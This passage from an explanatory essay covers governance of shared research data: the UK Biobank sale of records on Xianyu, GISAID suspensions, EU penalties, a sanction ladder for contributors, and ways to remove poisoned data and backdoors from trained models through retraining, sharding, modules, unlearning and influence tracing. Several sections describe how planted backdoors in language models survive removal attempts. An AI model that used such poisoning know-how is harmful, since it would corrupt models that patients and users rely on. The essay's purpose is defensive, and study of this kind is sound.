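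On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba site where individuals sell to one another. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), staff then went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. Staff traced these three to approved projects by comparing samples and screenshots with UK Biobank's records.

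- At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data and offer them for sale.
- At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done the same through a registered researcher's account.
- In the remaining listing, a screenshot showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a joint project of Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that Beijing Chao-Yang obtained while investigating came from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank had no clear explanation for this when the report came out in June.

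UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its monitoring found the listings on Alibaba. The independent expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It could not independently verify much of what the hospitals told it.

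On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers and stopped every analysis in progress. It emailed 28,582 people about the closure and said it expected to reopen in early May, which the committee later called unrealistic. Researchers replied that they would miss deadlines for theses, conference papers and funded projects.

The committee also examined the copies that researchers had downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted it after their contracts ended. Some may have deleted the data without confirming it. UK Biobank's contract let it audit the institutions, and the committee recommended that it start with the riskiest cases.

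UK Biobank could suspend an institution that did not meet its reporting duties, but suspension means little to an institution that has finished its project and no longer needs access. A steward has more leverage if it asks for proof of deletion while the member still wants something, such as approval for its next project.

### Banning a hospital for what one person did

UK Biobank banned all four hospitals it had linked to the listings. In the Xiangya and Tongji cases, the person who exported the data was not registered on the project, so UK Biobank had no personal access to cancel. The hospital had signed the contract and could supervise its staff. Banning it gives other hospitals a reason to monitor who uses their logins.

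A ban on a whole institution also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, and it skips every milder step. This is defensible when data is offered for sale, because listing half a million people's records on a shopping site is a deliberate act. It is harder to defend for Beijing Chao-Yang and the China-Japan Union Hospital, which UK Biobank banned while it was still investigating. The committee says it may revisit those two bans. But in a later set of answers, UK Biobank described the banned institutions as "responsible", which goes further than the committee's findings about these two.

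A suspension pending the outcome would have protected the data just as well. The platform was closed to everyone anyway.

Bans on institutions may also discourage whistleblowers. A researcher who sees a colleague selling data now knows that reporting it could end their own project, and UK Biobank learned of this breach only because somebody reported it. UK Biobank could reduce this problem by promising lighter treatment to institutions that report their own breaches and help investigate them.

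Closing the platform was a containment measure, because any user could have exported records in the same way. But it affected innocent researchers with deadlines as much as a suspension would have. The volunteers could impose their own sanction by withdrawing from the study. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could still contact had confirmed that they would withdraw.

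### A slow reopening

In its *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026) on the breach, the UK government promised new guidance on controlling research data. The Department of Health and Social Care published the guidance for genomic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on 2 July.

UK Biobank then planned to reopen its platform in stages from September. Its chief executive extended every project by six months to make up for the closure (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). At first researchers would be able to analyse data but not download any results. Staff would later check a limited number of downloads by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The committee had estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

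Collins also limited access to those in good standing, meaning that researchers and their institutions have completed their training and annual reports and confirmed data deletion for every finished project. This gives many of the 700 institutions a reason to reply. He warned that researchers who post participants' data online with their code will face sanctions, even though such postings are usually careless.

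According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts also had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. UK Biobank is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

Researchers were still asking for access in mid-September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the national health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December session on the staged reopening but gives no date for their return. Thousands of researchers have therefore lost access for at least half a year because of a breach involving a handful of others.

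### Suspensions and appeals at GISAID

It can be hard to decide whether somebody has broken a rule, as the virus database GISAID shows. To get access, users must agree to give credit, to make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratories that supplied the data, and not to pass the data to anyone who has not accepted the terms.

In March 2023 an international group of scientists analysed genetic sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan that Chinese researchers had briefly made available on GISAID. The group posted its report before the Chinese team had published its own paper, and GISAID suspended the group's access. GISAID said the scientists had broken terms they had accepted and had known that the contributors' paper was under peer review. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate and had kept to the terms.

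The following month, the journal *Science* reported that other researchers had lost access or feared losing it. Some complained that they could not tell who made these decisions or how to challenge them. GISAID defended its enforcement, saying it protects the people who contribute data.

Both sides in the Huanan dispute could sincerely believe they were right, because people can disagree about what counts as best efforts. An embargo like dbGaP's is easier to apply because it has an end date. If a steward uses a vague rule, someone independent needs to interpret it, or the organisation that made the accusation will also hear the complaint. Appeals about virus data must also be quick, because a suspension that lasts through an outbreak may do irreversible harm.

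### European fines for users and holders

The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, sets penalties for both those who supply data to a pool and those who use it. National authorities will issue permits for research on health data, including training AI models, and organisations that hold health data will have to supply it.

| Who | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Data user | Breaking the terms of a permit | Loss of the permit and exclusion for up to five years |
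| Data user | Using data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify people | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Data holder | Withholding data to obstruct their use, or missing the deadline for supplying them | A fine for each day of delay |
| Data holder | Repeatedly failing to cooperate with the authority | Exclusion from applying for data for up to five years |
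| Either | Breaching certain other duties | A fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for genomic and clinical trial data from March 2031, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will enforce them.

Under the European rule, a data holder that loses the right to request data must still supply its own. Expulsion would release a free rider from that duty. If the ten hospitals expelled one for sending no scans, it would lose the model but would no longer have to send any. The daily fine also grows with the delay, so a hospital that is a week late pays far less than one that holds out for a year.

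The regulation includes some protection against unfair penalties. The authority must tell the accused what it has found and give them up to four weeks to respond. When setting a fine, it must consider whether the breach was deliberate or negligent and whether there were earlier breaches. Courts can review the decision.

Contributing bad data gets less attention than withholding data. Datasets can carry a quality label, which an authority can withdraw if the data do not deserve it. Withdrawing the label would warn users about data from the hospital with the outdated scanner, but it would do little to deter someone who poisons data deliberately.

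### A fair ladder for contributors

Misusing pooled data is easier to punish than contributing bad data. When somebody sells records or publishes too early, the breach has a date and can usually be traced to someone. A false label could be a mistake, a fabrication or an attack, and the steward may not discover it until long afterwards. Stewards also need contributors, so they may hesitate to offend them.

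A steward can still act under this uncertainty if it uses different standards of proof for quarantining data and for punishing people. Let B be the benefit of acting against a real saboteur and C the cost of acting against an honest member. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of sabotage exceeds

C / (B + C)

Suppose that quarantining a batch prevents 100 units of harm if the batch is poisoned and causes 1 unit of harm through delay if it is not. Quarantine is then justified when the probability of sabotage is above about 1%. Expelling the sender might add only 10 units of benefit once the batch is in quarantine, while losing an honest hospital might do 90 units of harm, so the threshold for expulsion is 90%. In the earlier example, one bad batch gave a 17% probability of sabotage, which is high enough for quarantine but far too low for expulsion.

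For the ten hospitals, the ladder could look like this.

| What the steward knows | What happens to the data | What happens to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A batch fails a check | The steward quarantines the batch | It learns the reason and can correct and resend the scans |
| An avoidable fault returns after a warning | The steward also checks more scans from later batches | It waits for payment until its batches pass |
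| The hospital refuses an audit or cannot produce the original scans | The steward quarantines everything since the last successful audit | It cannot contribute until it cooperates |
| An audit finds invented records | The steward removes them and rechecks the rest | It repays the money and is suspended for a fixed period |
| There is strong evidence that the hospital's management meant to damage the model | The steward removes all its data | It is expelled and reported to the authorities |

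The steward can take the first three steps without knowing anyone's intentions. An honest hospital with poor labels can show its original scans and explain how it labelled them. The hospital with the old scanner would pass the audit, and the steward should respond to its grainy images by recording the type of scanner or helping to pay for a new one. If an intruder planted the marked scans, the hospital is a victim too and should be able to return once it has secured its network.

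None of the steps short of expulsion gives a hospital a weaker diagnostic model, because its patients would bear the penalty. Expulsion would also penalize patients, but the steward could let them be diagnosed at another member hospital if one is close enough.

Every hospital should also be able to appeal to a panel of people who did not make the original decision, such as radiologists from outside the pool. The hospital needs to see which scans the steward objects to. The panel also needs to see the filter's settings, but the hospital does not, and sharing them would help an attacker avoid detection next time. The disputed scans can stay in quarantine during the appeal, so the steward loses little by giving the hospital time to prepare. This ladder is only a proposal, and the published cases offer little evidence about how contributors would respond to it.

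### Coming back under another name

Expelling a member from an open pool sets them back only by the effort of building a new identity. If accounts are free and new ones have full rights, that takes a few minutes. In AfriSpeech-200, a barred recorder who came back would have had to repeat the unpaid probation. Repeating unpaid work matters to someone who fabricates recordings for money, but it may not deter a saboteur.

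Requiring a deposit that members forfeit if caught cheating has the same weakness. If checks catch each attack with probability q, an attacker loses an average of q/(1 − q) deposits before one succeeds. With a 90% chance of being caught and a $5 deposit, the average loss is $45. A $1,000 deposit would raise that to $9,000 but would drive away almost every volunteer.

Hospitals cannot easily change their names, but the people who work there can move elsewhere or log in under someone else's name. The Xiangya and Tongji exports both went through registered researchers' accounts. UK Biobank had introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but this does not stop a researcher from helping a colleague log in.

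Stewards can make it harder for a banned researcher to regain access by changing institutions. NIH requires a user who changes employers to close the project and apply again, and the new institution must certify that the lead researcher has no known sanctions. This check works only if the new institution finds out about the ban. A shared list of banned researchers would help, but a mistaken ban would then affect somebody's access to other pools too. A steward should therefore add names only after any appeal is over.

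Exclusion works best against members who want to stay, such as a careless hospital that needs the model or a researcher whose career depends on the data. It does much less to deter a hostile hospital, which may have achieved its aim by the time anyone notices. The steward can cancel its membership quickly, but any backdoor it planted stays in every model already trained on its scans.

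## Removing bad data after models have been trained on it

The steward can delete the hostile hospital's scans from the pool, but those marked scans have already helped set the weights of the model the ten hospitals use. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why nobody can simply subtract a scan's contribution from the weights. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps left, so a marked scan changes every step that follows it. Developers also feed in examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore consider a scan removed if the removal method produces models that follow the same distribution as models trained without that scan.

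The steward has four ways of dealing with the model.

| Remedy | Work needed to remove one contributor | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a clean release | The whole training run | Complete, if the steward has found all the bad data |
| Retrain one shard of 20 | About 5% of the run | The same, if the contributor's data were all in that shard |
| Detach the contributor's module | Almost none | Complete for data that only that module learned from |
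| Approximate unlearning | Usually a small part of the run | None without testing, and often poor |

### Retraining from a clean release

If the hospitals built their model by fine-tuning a public one, they can go back to the public model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Removing poison from a pretraining set takes far more work, because the developer has to repeat all of the training.

Retraining also removes only the bad data the steward has found. If the hostile hospital planted 600 marked scans and the steward identifies 350, the other 250 are used to train the new model and may plant the backdoor again. For this reason, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) rejects retraining as the gold standard when some manipulated data may remain unidentified. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, make the same point and propose a method that changes the weights directly,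 using the known part of the poison. Their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

### Retraining one shard

SISA training, proposed by Bourtoule and colleagues, limits how far any record's influence can spread. The steward divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new scan. With 20 equal shards, each accounts for 5% of the training. If all the hostile hospital's scans are in one shard, the steward retrains only that shard's model. If the scans were spread across all the shards, all 20 models would need retraining, so keeping each contributor's data together reduces the work of removing it.

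Requests from individual patients are harder to contain. Eight records chosen at random fall, on average, into

20 · (1 − 0.95⁸) ≈ 6.7

shards, or a third of the system. To save more work, Bourtoule and colleagues add each shard's data in 50 slices and keep a copy of the weights from before each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy that predates the unwanted record. They handled eight removals from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 removals from a set of house-number images 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

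On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the same arrangement was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Each shard held too little data for the task. Under the accuracy formula from the hospital example, a model trained on 2,000 scans reaches 0.91, but one trained on a twentieth of them reaches 0.75, and voting recovers only part of the difference. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss on complex tasks to about two points by starting every shard from a model pretrained on other data. This helps only if the pretrained model is clean, because every shard's model inherits its faults.

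Voting offers some protection even before anyone finds the poisoned data, since a backdoor confined to one shard controls only one vote in 20, but an attacker with accounts in 11 shards would control the result.

### Detaching a contributor's module

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, adds a module and trains only that module on its private data. The owner then sends back the module and keeps the data. In the combined model, a router chooses which modules process each piece of text. To remove an owner, the steward deletes that owner's module and router entry, with no further training.

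When Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. A version with three private modules averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A similar model trained on all the data together did moderately better, at 51.5, but used about twice the computation. With the same computation as the modular version, and so half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

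The score of 47.8 was reached with a final step that adjusts the whole router on public text resembling the owners' private data. This step probably leaves a faint trace of each owner in the router entries that remain after that owner is removed. A steward who wants a strict guarantee of removal could skip the step and accept a score of 46.7.

Modules suit a pool with a few large, identifiable contributors. They would not help if 250 poisoned web pages were in the training data for the public model, which every module builds on. The steward also cannot detach a module from copies of the model that others have already downloaded.

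### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning means adjusting a finished model, with less computation than retraining, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model on the bad examples but adds η·∂L/∂w to each weight instead of subtracting it, which makes the model worse at reproducing those examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model that judged film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None removed every kind of poison.

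In one test, poisoned data had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining from scratch. Gradient ascent instead lowered accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But further clean training usually failed to undo poisoning that targeted particular images, even though overall accuracy stayed high.

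Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, and experiments on simpler models support this. The explanation is also consistent with the calculation for the marked scans, where training on honest scans never corrects the mark's weight.

Gradient ascent can also replace one backdoor with another. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) point out in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that lowering the probability of the attacker's answer raises the probabilities of the others. The hospitals' model has only two answers, so it might go from missing every tumour on marked scans to reporting a tumour on all of them. A steward who checked only whether the model had stopped missing those tumours would think the repair had worked.

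Chapagain and colleagues instead insert the suspected trigger into clean texts and train the model to give the same answer with and without it. This did better than the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In the worst case, though, the repaired model was 31.7 points less accurate on texts with the trigger than a model retrained without poison. The method also depends on a good guess at the trigger, and its designers say it doesn't guarantee deletion.

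Removing one known backdoor sometimes weakens unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with several backdoors. In one of the larger models, training it to ignore the trigger that switched it to German also suppressed a separate backdoor that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived nearly intact when the researchers removed other kinds. The same amount of training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors, but that training was short, and Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly over longer clean training.

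Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. Some backdoors survive this process, however, and a steward wouldn't know whether the attacker's was one of them.

In tests on image models, ordinary accuracy was a poor measure of whether poisoned data's effects had been removed. *MUBox* (2025) reports that several removal methods improved or preserved accuracy without removing the poison, and that some left the attack working almost 100% of the time. In one test in *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), a method cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell from 95.6% to 77.7%.

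Unlearning can also create new risks. Someone who has a model's weights from before and after an update can compare them to work out what the developer removed. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that exactly reconstructed 51% of the removed texts after one approximate unlearning method, compared with 5% after retraining. A patient who withdraws could therefore lose privacy if the steward releases an updated model while old copies still circulate. *Hidden Poison* describes attackers who use a deletion request to activate dormant poison, which is a reason to test a model after every removal.

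### Tracing misbehaviour to a contribution

All these remedies require the steward to know which data to remove. Suppose a radiologist notices that the model has missed an obvious tumour, but nobody has spotted the faint mark on the scan. Tracing methods rank the training examples by how much each one contributed to the error.

Let gₜ be the list of derivatives of the model's error on the puzzling scan, treating the answer it gave as the correct one, and let gᵢ be the same list for training example i and its label. A small training step on example i changes the error on the puzzling scan by about

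−η · (gₜ · gᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A large positive product means that example i made the wrong answer more likely. The hostile hospital's scans should rank high because they share both the mark and the answer "no tumour". A more elaborate calculation, the influence function, also allows for how the other examples would pull the weights back.

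*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* adds a check that alters the affected test image in several ways and recalculates the influence scores. The scores of poisoned examples tend to collapse because the alterations break their link with the image, while the scores of clean examples fall less consistently. Once the steward has a few suspect scans, they can use the pool's versioned manifests to trace them to a batch and hospital.

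Tracing can work well when the poison is fairly plentiful. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned 2.5% to 50% of the data used to fine-tune models that summarise text. They searched the most influential fifth of the examples, which included 87 to 89% of the poison, for signs such as toxic language or altered facts. Of the examples they flagged, 85 to 92% were poisoned. Gradient ascent on those examples ended the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and in 78 to 82% when attackers tried to evade the defence. The quality of the summaries hardly changed, so this is a better result than Pawelczyk and colleagues found for the same technique.

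The two studies used different models and attacks, and Thota and Nilizadeh's poison had no trigger, so their success may not carry over to backdoors. If an attacker had planted 2,500 examples, the first step would also miss about 300 of them, because they would fall outside the most influential fifth.

*Daunce* (2025) reports tracing outputs to training examples in two commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. When a prompt triggered a planted backdoor, the highest-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that narrows the search to particular words in a document, which could help a steward identify an unknown trigger. But somebody first has to notice the model misbehaving, and a backdoor may have no visible effect until an attacker uses it.

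Different tracing methods often rank the same training examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that, even with exact calculation, asking what would happen if an example were missing can produce a different ranking from asking what would happen if it counted for more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The hospitals should therefore agree on a method before any dispute arises, and use its ranking to decide which original scans to inspect.

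### Recalling a dataset

A steward who finds bad data also has to reach everyone who has already used it. The best-known attempt to do this involves LAION-5B, a list of nearly 6 billion image links and captions that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION took the list offline.

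In August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B from which it had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. People who still held the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the links that had been removed. But anyone had been able to download LAION-5B, so LAION had no complete list of people to contact, and the new version did not change models already trained on the old one.

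Withdrawn datasets often stay in use. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two of the three collections, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Both remained available through copies and derived datasets, and researchers kept publishing work based on them.

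The same thing can happen with unintended errors. In 2020 Gregory Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that microbial DNA in blood and tumour samples could distinguish many types of cancer. Abraham Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 and found two serious errors. Most of the sequences counted as bacterial were human, partly because the reference genomes were contaminated, a problem Breitwieser and colleagues had described in 2019. A step meant to make the samples comparable had also given each cancer type an artificial signature, even for microbes that nobody had detected, and the machine-learning models had learned to recognise these signatures.

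*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. By then, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen other published studies had used the same data, and their results were probably invalid too. The retraction covered only the one paper, so other journals and authors had to decide what to do about the rest.

Recall is easier when the steward knows who has the data. After the consent mistake at dbGaP, NIH could tell 64 approved users to destroy their copies because it had a record of each one. A list of users isn't enough, as UK Biobank's hundreds of unconfirmed deletions show. The steward also needs to know which release each user trained on and which models resulted. Anyone who passes on a derived dataset should have to keep the same records.

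The steward should tell users which files are bad, how serious the problem is and by what date they must respond. Users who discover a fault should have to report it to the steward and warn people who use their models. A few wrong labels may justify only a note in the next release, but a suspected backdoor in a diagnostic model is a reason to stop using the model until it is retrained.

Payment is the hardest part to arrange. If data users pay for retraining, they have a reason to ignore the notice, and if the steward pays, it has a reason not to send one. A shared fund would weaken both incentives. Suppose retraining would cost each of 100 users $20,000, and each year there is a 2% chance of a recall that affects them all. The expected cost is $40,000 a year, or $400 per user, which an access fee could cover. The fund would need reserves or insurance, because a single recall would cost $2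 million. It couldn't realistically pay to retrain the largest language models, so their developers would have to insure themselves or rely on less certain repairs.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can sometimes force a developer to act. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as data:

- Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts.
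- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid $1.5 million.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed in 2023 to delete the images from its facial recognition system and the models developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders avoid the uncertainties of unlearning because they require a company to delete the whole model. They also stop the company from keeping the benefit of data it should never have had, which a fine may not do if it is less than the model's value.

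These orders have limited reach, however. They punish improper collection or use, so they offer little help against poison in data that a developer obtained lawfully. The companies settled all three cases, so the courts did not decide how far the FTC's power extends. The FTC also relies heavily on a company to identify which of its models used the data. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but an outsider would struggle to check such a statement without good training records. An order also binds the company it names but not other people, who may already have downloaded the model's weights or trained other models on its output.

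Such an order could be badly out of proportion if applied to a pool. If one of several hundred contributors had no right to share its records, deleting the entire model would destroy the work of all the others. A pool that trained its model in shards or modules could offer to delete only the affected part, but it would have to prove that the contributor's data had never gone anywhere else.
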